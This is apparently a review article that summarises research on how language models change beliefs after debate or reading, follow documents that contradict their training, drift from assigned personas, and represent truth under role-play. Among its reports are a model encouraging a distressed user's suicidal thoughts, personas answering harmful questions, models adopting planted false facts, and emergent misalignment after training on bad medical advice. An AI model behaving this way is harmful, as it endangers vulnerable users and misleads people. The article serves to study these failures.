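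| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

GPT-5 changed its position most often in conversation, while Grok 4's stated beliefs changed most after reading. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, debate moved GPT-5 an average of 29 points from its first position, compared with 19 for Claude Sonnet 4, so GPT-5's changes were not just small steps across the midpoint.

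The two halves of the table used different questions, so argument may not be as much more effective than reading as the table suggests. The conversations were about moral dilemmas and about whether to answer risky requests, and the researchers chose requests on which the two models had disagreed. The reading and research tests used 51 survey questions on political topics such as gun control and abortion. Models may hold their political answers more firmly. A fair comparison would need to use the same questions for both activities.

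### Whether actions followed words

The study's results support a weaker claim than its abstract, which says that changes in behaviour align with changes in stated belief. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated beliefs more often than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite. After reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its actions about twice as often as its stated beliefs. Even where the two percentages are close, as with Claude after reading, the beliefs and actions may have changed on different questions. Geng and colleagues acknowledge the gap elsewhere in the paper and call it a partial misalignment.

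Research changed stated beliefs less than reading did in every model, and GPT-5's stated beliefs hardly changed at all. Yet behaviour changed nearly as often after research as after reading. One explanation is that the models' actions vary from one run to the next whatever they have read. The main results include no condition in which a model chose twice with nothing in between, so it's hard to know how much of the behavioural change the text caused.

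Over ten rounds of persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude changed most of their stated beliefs early, but their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A user who checked only the stated beliefs would think the model had stopped changing when its actions were still shifting.

The models' stated beliefs generally moved towards the politics of the material they had read. Conservative material, which included *The Conservative Mind* and the policy programme *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, had a larger effect than progressive material such as *Development as Freedom*. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the models' progressive starting point, which left more room to move right, as in the political questionnaires. Longer extracts from conservative works usually produced more change, while progressive works sometimes produced none, and any change they did produce came early.

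The researchers also tested which parts of a text changed the model's answers. For each survey question, they blanked out the sentences closest in meaning, up to a limit of 200. Grok 4 still changed 90 per cent of its answers after the conservative material, the same as with the full text. This rate is much higher than in the table because the test covered only selected topics and books. They conclude that a book's general framing matters more than its specific information on a topic.

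The reverse test weakens that conclusion. When Grok read only the 50 most relevant conservative sentences, it again changed 90 per cent of its answers, so either those sentences or the rest of the book was enough on its own. Such a high rate also leaves little room for a difference between the two to show, and DeepSeek V3.1's changes were too small and irregular to settle the question.

### A document that contradicts the model

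A document can also contradict a model's training on questions of fact, which have agreed answers, unlike questions of politics and morals. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the simplest example, a context which states that the capital of France is London. A model asked for the capital of France can follow the document or its training. Researchers call this disagreement between document and training a context-memory conflict, to distinguish it from conflicts between two documents or within the training text.

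Early results on whether models follow text that contradicts their training were hard to reconcile. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their learned answer about 47 per cent of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues had a language model write fluent passages supporting the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96 per cent of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. A passage with one name swapped looks wrong because it still contains details that fit the original name, while the fluent passages had no such mismatch.

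He then tested five more recent models on 450 questions, mostly about who made or wrote something. Before each question he put one sentence that confidently stated a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 per cent. In another version, the model first answered the question without the sentence, then read that a new source disagreed and answered again. Having its own answer in the context made a model more resistant, but Claude still followed the false sentence 85.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0 per cent.

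These rates don't mean that the models accepted the false sentences as true. Someone who supplies a sentence and then asks a question about it usually wants the answer in the sentence. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to rely only on the document, they followed the document nearly every time, but when told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6 and 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A few words of instruction can therefore matter more than anything about the fact itself, though telling a model to use its own knowledge works poorly on some models.

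Supplied data that contradicts what a model learned in training seems to do little harm when the task is only to write it up. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) gave models true, invented and false facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked for a fluent text. With Kimi K3 as the judge, texts based on false facts scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than texts based on true ones. The difference was three to four times larger with DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose scores agreed less well with people's. The researchers chose local subjects because models are less likely to know them, so contradicting something well known might do more harm.

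### Famous facts and changeable ones

A model's confidence in a fact is hard to observe, so Jeripity Venkata estimated it from the number of views of the relevant Wikipedia page. A model should have learned a fact more firmly the more often it comes up in the training text. When the models had already given their own answers, all five resisted the false sentence more on popular subjects. The difference was clearest in Llama 4 Maverick, which followed the false sentence on 84.6 per cent of the obscure questions but only 53.8 per cent of the popular ones. When the models had not answered first, popularity made almost no difference to the other four. He warns that the plausibility of the false answers may also have affected the results. A randomly chosen director is probably easier to reject for *The Dark Knight* than for a film few people have seen.

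Popularity may not be the best measure for every kind of fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that popularity predicted a model's response to contradiction less well than how changeable or disputed the fact was, and that models were harder to persuade on changeable facts. The second result is surprising, since one would expect a model to accept correction most readily on facts that go out of date. Jeripity Venkata tried a similar measure, the number of edits to a subject's entry in the Wikidata database, and found that it predicted nothing. His questions were about films and books, whose directors and authors don't change, so both findings may be right for their own material.

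Attempts to find the mechanism have also produced mixed results. Some researchers identified attention heads (parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another) that seemed to steer the model towards the document, and other heads that seemed to steer it towards what it had learned in training. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), later work found that these heads can swap roles when the conflict between the two sources becomes slightly stronger or weaker. Adjusting one head is therefore unlikely to make a model rely consistently on either source.

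### Plausible errors

Models follow a false document less often when the claim is obviously false. ConflictBank, a 2024 dataset, paired more than half a million claims with evidence. *MillStone* (2025) summarises ConflictBank's findings, including that reasonable-looking contradictions confused models more than plain factual errors did, and that larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones of the same family.

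*Task Matters* (2025) controlled plausibility by having a language model rewrite a contradicting passage to make it less believable while keeping the contradiction. Jeripity Venkata cites the paper's result for GPT-5.2. The model's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2 per cent to 33.7 per cent when the context contained a highly plausible contradiction.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) ran a test with more specialised facts in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They started with 150 difficult multiple-choice questions in psychology, economics and health and kept the 86 that suited the test and that each of their five models answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time, so the models knew the facts in question. For each question, a language model wrote a convincing document supporting the most tempting wrong answer, without being told that the answer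 was wrong.

The five models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, mostly chose the document's answer. They did so less often on two older sets of contradictions, and the psychology documents misled them most. The models usually kept their own answers only on FaithEval, an older set that contains openly counterfactual claims. GPT and Claude consistently resisted more than the other three. Plausible errors are probably harder to catch in specialist subjects, because a well-written but false account of a psychological theory doesn't clash with common sense.

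### Whether the model mentions the conflict

In Luo and colleagues' test, the models pointed out that the document contradicted their learned answer in only about a third of responses. They did so least often with the psychology documents, which also misled them most. Every model was more likely to keep its learned answer when it mentioned the conflict, but this correlation doesn't show that prompting a model to look for conflicts would make it resist misleading documents. Gemini and the Qwen models sometimes pointed out the contradiction but still chose the document's answer.

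Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their written reasoning, which chat products often hide from users, than in the explanation that came with the answer. Claude mentioned it more often in the explanation.

The researchers also put the false documents into realistic requests, from updating personal notes to drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely than the others to refuse the more serious requests. GPT-5.4 usually did the work but corrected the error more often than any other model. Luo and colleagues think a careful assistant should comply less and warn more as the possible harm grows, but none of the five models did this consistently.

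None of these experiments assigned a persona, but they suggest what would happen if a developer gave a Darwin persona a Victorian textbook to answer from. If told to rely on the book, the model would probably repeat its outdated science, most readily on obscure points. On famous topics such as heredity, it would be more likely to give the modern answer, especially if it had already done so in the conversation. Pointing out that the book is wrong by modern standards would be an anachronism for Darwin, though it would help a user who was drafting a health leaflet.

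## Keeping a persona through a long conversation

Each reply a model writes becomes part of the context for the next one, so the few sentences describing a persona are soon followed by thousands of words of conversation that also influence the model. Persona drift is movement away from the assigned persona, or from the default assistant, as a conversation goes on. Examples include simulated pupils who drop a misconception after any feedback and an assistant whose opinions change during a debate.

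*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated patients who start out clinically depressed but are thriving after a few turns with a therapist, so a trainee therapist would learn little from them.

### Three measures of consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues had pairs of language models talk to each other, with at least one playing a persona. The personas were chat partners with a life story, students with a preferred way of learning, and patients with a mental health problem. Llama 3.1 70B judged whether two pieces of text, x and y, were consistent, with J(x, y) = 1 if they were and J(x, y) = 0 if they conflicted.

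Suppose P is the persona's description and r₁ … r_T are its lines in the conversation. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the description:

(1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ)

Line-to-line consistency compares each line with all the persona's earlier ones. A single conflict is enough for a line to fail, which is why the formula takes the minimum:

(1/(T − 1)) Σ minᵢ<ₜ J(rᵢ, rₜ)

For Q&A consistency, the model answers the same K questions about the persona after every line:

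(1/(TK)) Σ Σ J(aₖ, âₜₖ)

where aₖ is the correct answer to question k according to the description and âₜₖ is the model's answer after line t. The judge wrote five multiple-choice questions for each persona.

An invented example shows how the measures can disagree. Marta is a baker who lives in Porto, and her description doesn't mention children. She speaks four times, and after each line the model answers one question about her job and one about her city.

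| Marta's line | Fits the description | Fits her earlier lines | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've had my bakery here in Lisbon for years." | 0 | – | 2 of 2 |
| "I've never lived anywhere but Lisbon." | 0 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| "My two sons help me in the shop." | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| "I never had children, so the bakery is my family." | 1 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| Score | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 8/8 = 1.00 |

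Marta talks about the wrong city twice, but the two lines agree with each other, so only comparing them with her description catches the mistake. The description neither confirms nor rules out that she has sons, so only comparing her lines with each other shows that she has contradicted herself about them.

The perfect score on the questions is not surprising, because the researchers gave the model the persona's description again whenever they asked them. The model could look up Marta's city and answer correctly whatever it had been saying in the conversation.

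One of their published conversations went much like Marta's. According to his description, a persona called Ethan grew up in Wisconsin and worked for a brewery, but in the conversation he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue. The judge marked his first two lines as contradictions but accepted the next three, giving him a score of 0.6, even though he was still talking about the invented job. It read each line without the rest of the conversation, and the later lines sounded like something an environmentalist might say.

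These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 8B, over conversations of 10 to 60 lines:

| Persona | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The chat partners hardly ever contradicted themselves, even though more than a third of their lines conflicted with the description. Like Ethan, they often seem to have invented a different life and kept to it. The prompts included reminders to stay in the role, but these were evidently not enough for a model of this size.

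The judge agreed with human raters about 80 per cent of the time, according to the paper's tables, and the raters agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. But the judge agreed with people only 50 per cent of the time on the chat partners' Q&A scores, and some of its decisions contradicted its own explanations. In one published conversation, a student who likes to connect different subjects asks how Zeus relates to Greek tragedy and philosophy. The judge explained that three of the student's five lines fitted this way of learning, but marked each of the three as a contradiction. The student scored 0.4, although all five lines look faithful to the persona.

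### Training a model to stay in character

To reduce drift, Abdulhai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce replies that earn a high reward. In their multi-turn version, the model held whole conversations. It wrote each line with everything up to that point in its context and received a reward based on the line's prompt-to-line consistency.

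Training raised the same measure by 58.5 per cent for chat partners, 20.6 per cent for students and 37.6 per cent for patients. These must be relative gains, since adding 58.5 points to the chat partners' 0.62 would exceed the maximum. If the gains were measured from the scores in the table, the new scores were about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. Reinforcement learning did better than two other kinds of fine-tuning on the same conversations, and consistency stayed high in the longest conversations.

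The model was trained to get high scores from a judge and then evaluated in the same way, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The researchers also report that human ratings of ten of the trained model's conversations support the result, but ten is a small sample.

A repetitive model can also score well on all three measures. Another published conversation, from before the training, features Anaís, a social work student from a Puerto Rican family in Chicago. In all five of her lines she talks about food bringing people together, and she twice thanks her partner for his interest in her story. She scored a perfect 1.0 against her description. She couldn't have done badly on line-to-line consistency either, because she kept making the same point and had little chance to contradict herself.

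Reinforcement learning could make this worse, since restating the description is a safe way to earn the reward. Abdulhai and colleagues noticed a related trade-off among the untrained models, where Mistral 7B was more consistent overall but Llama's conversations were more complex. In the survey tests, too, the models that followed a persona most reliably produced less varied statements.

The researchers themselves raise a different objection, that real people change. Their measure would penalize a patient who improved slowly with good therapy as well as one who recovered in two turns. To distinguish them, a test would have to specify how fast a patient could plausibly improve, which is much harder to write down than a fixed description.

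### A hundred rounds of conversation

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested much longer conversations of 102 rounds (one user message and one reply per round). They used seven models, including Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and HAL 9000, the computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They also ran the same conversations with each model without a persona.

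In one kind of conversation, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "Where did you grow up?" In the other, the user made ordinary requests taken from real chatbot logs, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a four-day itinerary for Lyon.

Testing a persona at many points in such a conversation would normally take a great deal of computation. To find out how Lestat answers 450 safety questions after 50 rounds, a researcher could hold 450 separate conversations of 50 rounds and ask one question at the end of each. Asking all 450 in one conversation would take less computation, but the questions would then become part of the conversation whose effect was being tested.

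The researchers avoided both problems with a method they call dialogue conditioning:

1. They generated each long conversation once and saved it.
2. They cut it at ten evenly spaced points. With 102 rounds, these fall after 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 rounds.
3. They placed each test question after each shortened conversation and generated only the answer to that question.

Each model had just 36 long conversations, one for each combination of nine speakers (eight personas and the default assistant), two kinds of conversation and two orderings of the user's messages. This design sacrifices some realism. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so the user never reacted to what the character had said, and few people ask a chatbot a hundred unrelated questions in a row.

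A model judge rated the characters' replies from 1 to 5 for knowledge, style and staying in character, and all three ratings fell over the conversation. When the user asked for help with tasks, the ratings had clearly fallen by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they became significantly worse only in the last rounds. The models had not run out of room for the text, since the longest conversation used 110,000 tokens in a model that can read 262,000.

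The characters faded towards the default assistant as the conversations went on. The researchers asked open-ended interview questions about personality and had the judge rate the answers on five traits. Over time, the ratings moved away from the character's known personality and towards those of the same model with no persona. The researchers also searched for words and phrases that distinguished a character's answers from the default assistant's. Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, used the word "magnificent", while the default answers contained phrases like "as an AI". By the last round, the number of such distinguishing patterns had fallen by 41 per cent.

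The change made the characters safer, even though long conversations are often thought to wear down a model's refusals. At the start, the characters were more willing than the default assistant to answer harmful questions, but their refusal rate then rose to about the assistant's level. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, first answered a question about killing someone painfully but refused it after 102 rounds.

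During the interviews, the characters also became more likely to refuse harmless questions. This doesn't fit a simple return to the default, because the default assistant refused such questions less often. Gemma's version of Mary Sibley, a witch from a television series, at first gave advice on staging a massacre for a TV show and later declined to. Perhaps the model had lost enough of the character to apply the assistant's rules, but the villainous text still in its context made it apply them too strictly.

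Larger models lost less of the persona, but the loss was still significant in the largest ones tested. These models are at least a year old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

### What questionnaires miss

A persona can fade in conversation without any change in how it describes itself. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method from clinical psychology in which a patient and someone who knows the patient fill in matching questionnaires. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, played personas with high, moderate or low levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) symptoms.

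Each persona talked for 18 turns with a partner who asked simple questions and gave no opinions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in the self-report questionnaire as the persona. Claude, GPT-5.1 and Gemini also read all seven models' conversations up to that point, without seeing the persona descriptions, and filled in the observer version. Scores on both versions run from 0 to 36.

| Persona | Change in self-report, turns 6 to 18 | Change in observer rating, turns 6 to 18 |
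|---|---|---|
| High ADHD | +0.20 | −3.50 |
| Moderate ADHD | 0.00 | −2.40 |
| Low ADHD | +0.18 | +0.19 |

The self-reports hardly changed, but observers saw symptoms fade in the high-symptom personas. Observers' scores for the high-ADHD persona fell most with GPT-5.1 (5.5 points) and least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.6). Because observers read the whole conversation up to each checkpoint, the last few turns alone may have shown a larger drop.

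Agreement among the observers fell from 0.83 to 0.69 as the conversations got longer, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Five psychologists rated 20 texts as a check, and their average ratings closely matched the models'. But those texts were short accounts of a working day, not conversations, so the check doesn't cover the ratings that showed the decline.

The self-reports most likely stay steady because the persona's description is still in the context. It lists the same symptoms that the questionnaire covers, so the model can copy the answers. To seem inattentive in conversation, the model has to think of ways to show it while talking about something else, such as losing the thread of a story. A questionnaire therefore tests only whether the model can still find its instructions, which it may do even when it isn't following them in conversation.

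Models' self-reports can differ widely from their behaviour even in a single answer. In a separate experiment, models with no persona rated themselves 14.7 on the ADHD scale, while observers rated their writing 2.2. With the high-ADHD persona, the ratings were 29.0 and 20.0.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues did find drift in their personality interviews, although they also asked the character about itself. Their questions were open-ended and a judge rated how the answers came across, so the interviews were closer to an observer's report than to a tick-box questionnaire. Their conversations were also much longer.

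Most tests of simulated survey respondents and political personas used multiple-choice answers, which is reasonable because a survey simulation needs those answers. But in a simulated focus group, questionnaires given before and after the discussion could show the persona unchanged even if the model had talked like an ordinary assistant for most of it.

### Consistency across tasks

A persona may also come through in one kind of writing but not another. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five models personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or political stance. With each persona, the models answered a survey and single questions, wrote an 800-word personal story and social media posts, and held a short conversation. For everything except the survey, GPT-4o judged which traits the text showed.

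Their measure of consistency is entropy, which is 0 when all the responses show the same trait and 1 when they are evenly spread:

−Σ P(x) log P(x) / log n

Here P(x) is the share of responses that show trait x, and n is the number of possible traits. If nine of a persona's ten responses sound happy and one sounds sad, the entropy is 0.47, so even a single exception raises it considerably. The researchers split responses that showed no clear trait equally between the options, so a persona that doesn't come through at all also scores badly.

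For Llama 3.3 70B, the entropy was 0.07 for happiness, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for political stance. Political stance probably scored worst because many of the tasks gave the model no occasion to express it. An authoritarian asked what music he likes can answer in character without revealing his politics, so high entropy for political stance does not always mean the model dropped the persona.

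Some unassigned traits were also very consistent. When the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B only an occupation, the entropy for happiness was 0.05, lower than when they told it to be happy or sad. The models had more trouble with careless, hostile or neurotic personas, which the researchers link to models' known tendency to give socially desirable answers. The problem resembles the difficulty with selfish characters in the villain tests.

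Entropy misses two ways a persona can fail to hold up. A persona that is supposed to be sad but always sounds happy would get a perfect score. So would one that is happy in every story and sad in every post, because the researchers calculate entropy within each task and then average the results. They also report how often each trait appeared on average, which would reveal the first problem and usually the second.

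Reusens and colleagues found that more context made personas more consistent, but their conversations had only two replies from the persona, so this need not contradict the fading over 102 rounds. A second reply gives a trait another chance to appear, long before the context holds enough other text to weaken it.

### Why personas return to the default

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the persona's description, so the model falls back on what it learned in training. This is plausible, but length can't be the whole explanation, because personas faded faster in a series of requests for help than in an interview, even when the researchers compared conversations with the same number of tokens.

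What the user asks for must also affect whether a model keeps its persona. Post-training gives the model a lot of practice at answering requests for recipes and travel plans as the default assistant, and if the persona is a vampire, there is no obvious way he would explain how to make shortbread. A question about the vampire's childhood is hard to answer without using the character.

The model's own replies probably add to the effect. Bigelow and colleagues treat each example in the context as evidence about who is speaking. On this account, once Lestat has given one recipe in the assistant's voice, that reply is evidence for the assistant and makes the next reply a little more likely to sound the same. In an interview, answers in character reinforce the persona instead, because each is another example of the character.

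None of these studies tested this directly. One could test it by taking a conversation full of ordinary requests and replacing the model's replies with ones written firmly in character. If the persona then lasted as long as it does in an interview, the model's own earlier replies would be the main cause of the fading, and if it still faded, the requests would be.

### The Assistant Axis

The default assistant can drift as well. Lu and colleagues studied this using a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks how close the model is to its default. They call it the Assistant Axis and found it in three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

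The researchers began with a list of 275 roles, from consultant and editor to ghost and leviathan. Each model answered 240 questions in every role, with five different system prompts, and a model judge picked out the answers that were in character. The researchers then averaged each model's internal activity over those answers to get a vector for each role.

They then looked for the directions along which these vectors differed most. In all three models, the main one ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like evaluator and reviewer. The default assistant was almost at the end of it, only 3 per cent of the way in from the edge, whereas on the next nine directions it was somewhere nearer the middle. The Assistant Axis itself is a simple subtraction:

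axis = average activity as the default assistant − average of the role vectors

The direction found by subtraction is much the same as the main direction found from the roles. The researchers recommend subtraction for other models because the direction along which roles differ most won't always have the assistant at one end.

To check that the axis affects behaviour, they pushed the models' activity along it. A small push away from the assistant made a model more likely to take on a role completely, for example by claiming to be a human lawyer rather than an AI that can help with legal questions. A large push often produced a mystical, theatrical style, regardless of the role.

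In ordinary conversations, a model's position on the axis depended on the subject. The model stayed near the assistant during coding, practical instructions and other well-defined tasks, and moved away when users described emotional distress or pressed it to reflect on its own nature. Lu and colleagues report that this movement predicts harmful or bizarre replies. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the assistant and ended up encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts.

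The researchers' remedy, called activation capping, keeps the model's activity within its normal range on the axis. With capping, Llama no longer gave that reply, and the researchers report fewer harmful replies overall with no loss of ability. But because capping works by holding the model close to the default assistant, it would not help keep a model in character as Lestat.

They conclude that post-training moves a model towards the assistant persona but holds it there only loosely. They also found nearly the same directions in the base version of Gemma, which suggests that the differences between roles come largely from pretraining. That fits the persona selection model.

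### Drift in both directions

This seems at first to conflict with the fading of personas, in which all seven models became more like the default. If a model is only loosely tied to the assistant character, one playing Lestat might be expected to drift into some other character instead.

The topics of the conversations explain much of this. Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw the persona fade fastest when users asked for recipes, travel plans and explanations, the same kind of request that Lu and colleagues found keeps a model close to the assistant. The persona lasted longer in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' interviews, which were about the character. Both findings can be explained without assuming that post-training pulls the model back equally strongly in every conversation. The assistant may be the most likely speaker when someone asks for help with a task, but much less likely when someone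 is in despair or asks whether the model is conscious.

The studies also differed in that one began with an assigned character and measured its text, while the other began with the default assistant and measured its internal activity. A loose tie to the assistant's role is enough to explain both results, since a model that is easy to move out of that role could be just as easy to move back into it.

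The untested case is a model playing an assigned persona with a distressed user. If the subject of the conversation affects drift most, a model playing Darwin for such a user should drift from him towards something more intimate or dramatic. If the model is constantly pulled towards its default, it should turn into a polite assistant instead. The closest evidence is from Abdulhai and colleagues, whose simulated patients recovered suddenly, which looks more like the second outcome. But those patients were talking to a helpful therapist, so they may have been imitating the calm advice already in the conversation.

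### Amplifying the system prompt

A persona prompt shifts the probability of each next word, but often too little to overcome the model's defaults. Dong and colleagues enlarge that shift while the model writes, without any further training. For each word, they run the model twice on the same conversation, once with the persona's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant." Each run gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the method combines the two:

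new score = z_persona + α (z_persona − z_default)

The model's softmax function then turns the new scores into probabilities. The difference in brackets is how the persona prompt changed the scores, and α sets how strongly to amplify that change. At α = 0, the model follows the persona prompt as usual. This technique is called contrastive decoding, and Jun and colleagues used the same principle to strengthen villain personas.

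Suppose a model is playing a six-year-old who has been asked for the melting point of iron, and only two next words are possible, "1,538" and "dunno". These invented scores show what happens:

| | "1,538" | "dunno" | Probability of "dunno" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 5 | 1 | 2% |
| Persona prompt (α = 0) | 3 | 2 | 27% |
| α = 1 | 1 | 3 | 88% |
| α = 2 | −1 | 4 | 99% |

The persona prompt had already made "dunno" more likely, but the correct answer was still ahead. Amplifying the change put the child's answer first.

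Dong and colleagues tested five models with public weights. The most striking results came from school maths problems, which the models had to answer as either a weak or a strong student. Another test told the model to be a specialist, such as a medical assistant, that answers questions in its own field and refuses all others. Each cell gives the percentage at α = 0, 1 and 2:

| Model | Weak student, correct | Strong student, correct | Specialist, suitable questions accepted |
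|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88 / 47 / 30 | 91 / 90 / 83 | 53 / 36 / 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91 / 32 / 11 | 93 / 90 / 76 | 89 / 84 / 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95 / 45 / 22 | 95 / 97 / 83 | 90 / 80 / 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 / 13 / 13 | 84 / 76 / 66 | 99 / 73 / 44 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 19 / 13 / 11 | 89 / 88 / 82 | 80 / 66 / 61 |

With an ordinary prompt, the three Qwen models playing a weak student still solved about nine problems in ten. At α = 1, they solved between a third and a half, which is much more believable for a pupil who struggles with maths. This is a large reduction in competence leakage, achieved without changing the models' weights.

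However, strong amplification damages the model's reasoning as well as sharpening the character. A strong student should do at least as well when the persona is amplified, but at α = 2 every model did worse. The specialists became better at refusing questions outside their field (Llama 3.1 8B went from 18 to 81 per cent), but they also refused many more questions they should have answered. The paper's text describes acceptance of suitable questions as stable or even rising, but in its own results acceptance fell.

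At α = 1, the five models became better at following detailed instructions about format and length, by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but four of them did worse at α = 2 than with no amplification. The best setting therefore depends on the task and the model, and finding it takes trial and error.

Lower accuracy alone doesn't make a convincing pupil, and the maths test didn't check whether the mistakes came from one misconception or were random slips. Running the model twice for every word roughly doubles the computation, and the method needs the full list of scores, which companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide.

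None of these tests involved a long conversation, and the method may work less well in one. Both runs use the same conversation with different system prompts. If the persona has faded because its description no longer has much influence on the next word, the two sets of scores will be nearly the same, and amplifying such a small difference has little effect unless α is very large. The method might work better if used from the first turn, since replies that stay in character would then build up in the context before the persona could fade.

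## Whether a model playing Darwin or Aristotle represents his beliefs as true

A language model that normally says the Earth orbits the Sun will say the Sun orbits the Earth when it plays Aristotle. Sturgeon and colleagues begin with this example and ask whether a persona changes only what the model says or also what it represents internally as true. Their test cases include Darwin but not Aristotle. They conclude that role-play is shallow when it comes from a system prompt, in-context examples or ordinary fine-tuning. Their evidence comes from truth probes and two tests of what a model does after making a false claim.

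### How a truth probe works

The researchers built their truth probe, which scores statements using the model's internal activity, in three steps:

1. They ran the model on 800 true and 800 false statements from a public collection by Marks and Tegmark.
2. At one layer of the network, they recorded the activity at each statement's last token. This is a long list of numbers, h.
3. They fitted a logistic regression, which finds weights w and a constant b that make the score s = w · h + b high for true statements and low for false ones.

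To test a persona, the researchers put its system prompt or examples before a new statement and read the probe's score again. They didn't ask the model whether the statement was true, so the score doesn't depend on an answer given in character. Because fine-tuning can change how a model represents truth, they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

A change of chat format can raise or lower every raw score at once. The researchers therefore also put scores on a common scale:

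z = (s − F) / (T − F)

F is the average score of statements known to be false, and T is the average score of statements known to be true. A typical falsehood has a z of 0 and a typical truth has a z of 1. The lift is how far z rises after an intervention.

### Comparing two kinds of falsehood

Nobody knows what Voldemort thinks about physics, but historians know roughly what an educated Victorian thought. The researchers could therefore sort statements by whether they are true today and whether the persona would have accepted them. Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Darwin:

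| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous ether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between the claims that the ether exists and that the Sun orbits the Earth. A model trained on modern text should treat both as false, but Darwin would have accepted only the first. If playing Darwin changed what the model represents as true, the score for the ether should rise but not the score for the Sun's orbit. If both rose equally, the persona would only have made the model score falsehoods higher in general.

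Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each kind for every persona. Half were about the persona's own field and half about general knowledge of the period.

### The personas and the training methods

Ten of the 15 personas are real people, including Herodotus, Machiavelli, Ada Lovelace, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon. The other five are types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a 1930s radio engineer, which reduce the influence of any one person's biography. The main tests used Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers repeated the most important ones on Qwen 3 8B.

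They produced each persona in four ways: with a system prompt, with up to 32 in-context examples, by fine-tuning on in-character answers, and with Maiya and colleagues' character training. In the first stage of character training, the model learned to prefer another model's in-character answers to its own ordinary ones. Both kinds of fine-tuned model also had the persona's system prompt during testing.

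The comparison case was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The main examples were models trained on bad medical advice. After this training, Llama gave misaligned answers to 6 per cent of open-ended questions, up from none.

### Whether the model adopted the persona

With the system prompt, Llama claimed the persona's identity every time, but its answers to open-ended questions averaged only 59.0 out of 100 for how well they fitted the character's worldview. After fine-tuning on answers, it claimed the identity slightly less often (98.4 per cent of the time), but its worldview score was much higher, at 86.8.

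In Berczi and colleagues' tests on models that readily take on personas, a short system prompt produced a persona at least as deep as fine-tuning did. Here, averaged over the 15 personas, the prompted model matched the fine-tuned one on identity but was much less in character on open-ended questions. The probe results for in-context examples should be interpreted with particular caution, because even 32 examples established the identity only about half the time and gave a worldview score of just 30.4.

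### Small lifts and large protection gaps

Fine-tuning on answers raised Llama's score for the persona's false beliefs by 0.05, to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. True statements that the persona would also have accepted scored 0.86. The figure for character training was 0.124. Emergent misalignment raised the score of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

Another set of results seems at first to contradict these small lifts. The researchers also calculated a protection gap:

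gap = change in score for falsehoods the persona would believe − change in score for falsehoods he would reject

At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.46 for 32 examples, 0.93 for fine-tuning on answers and 0.56 for character training. It is easy to misread 0.86 as meaning that the prompt moved Darwin's errors most of the way to "true". The changes in raw score at layer 30 show what happened instead:

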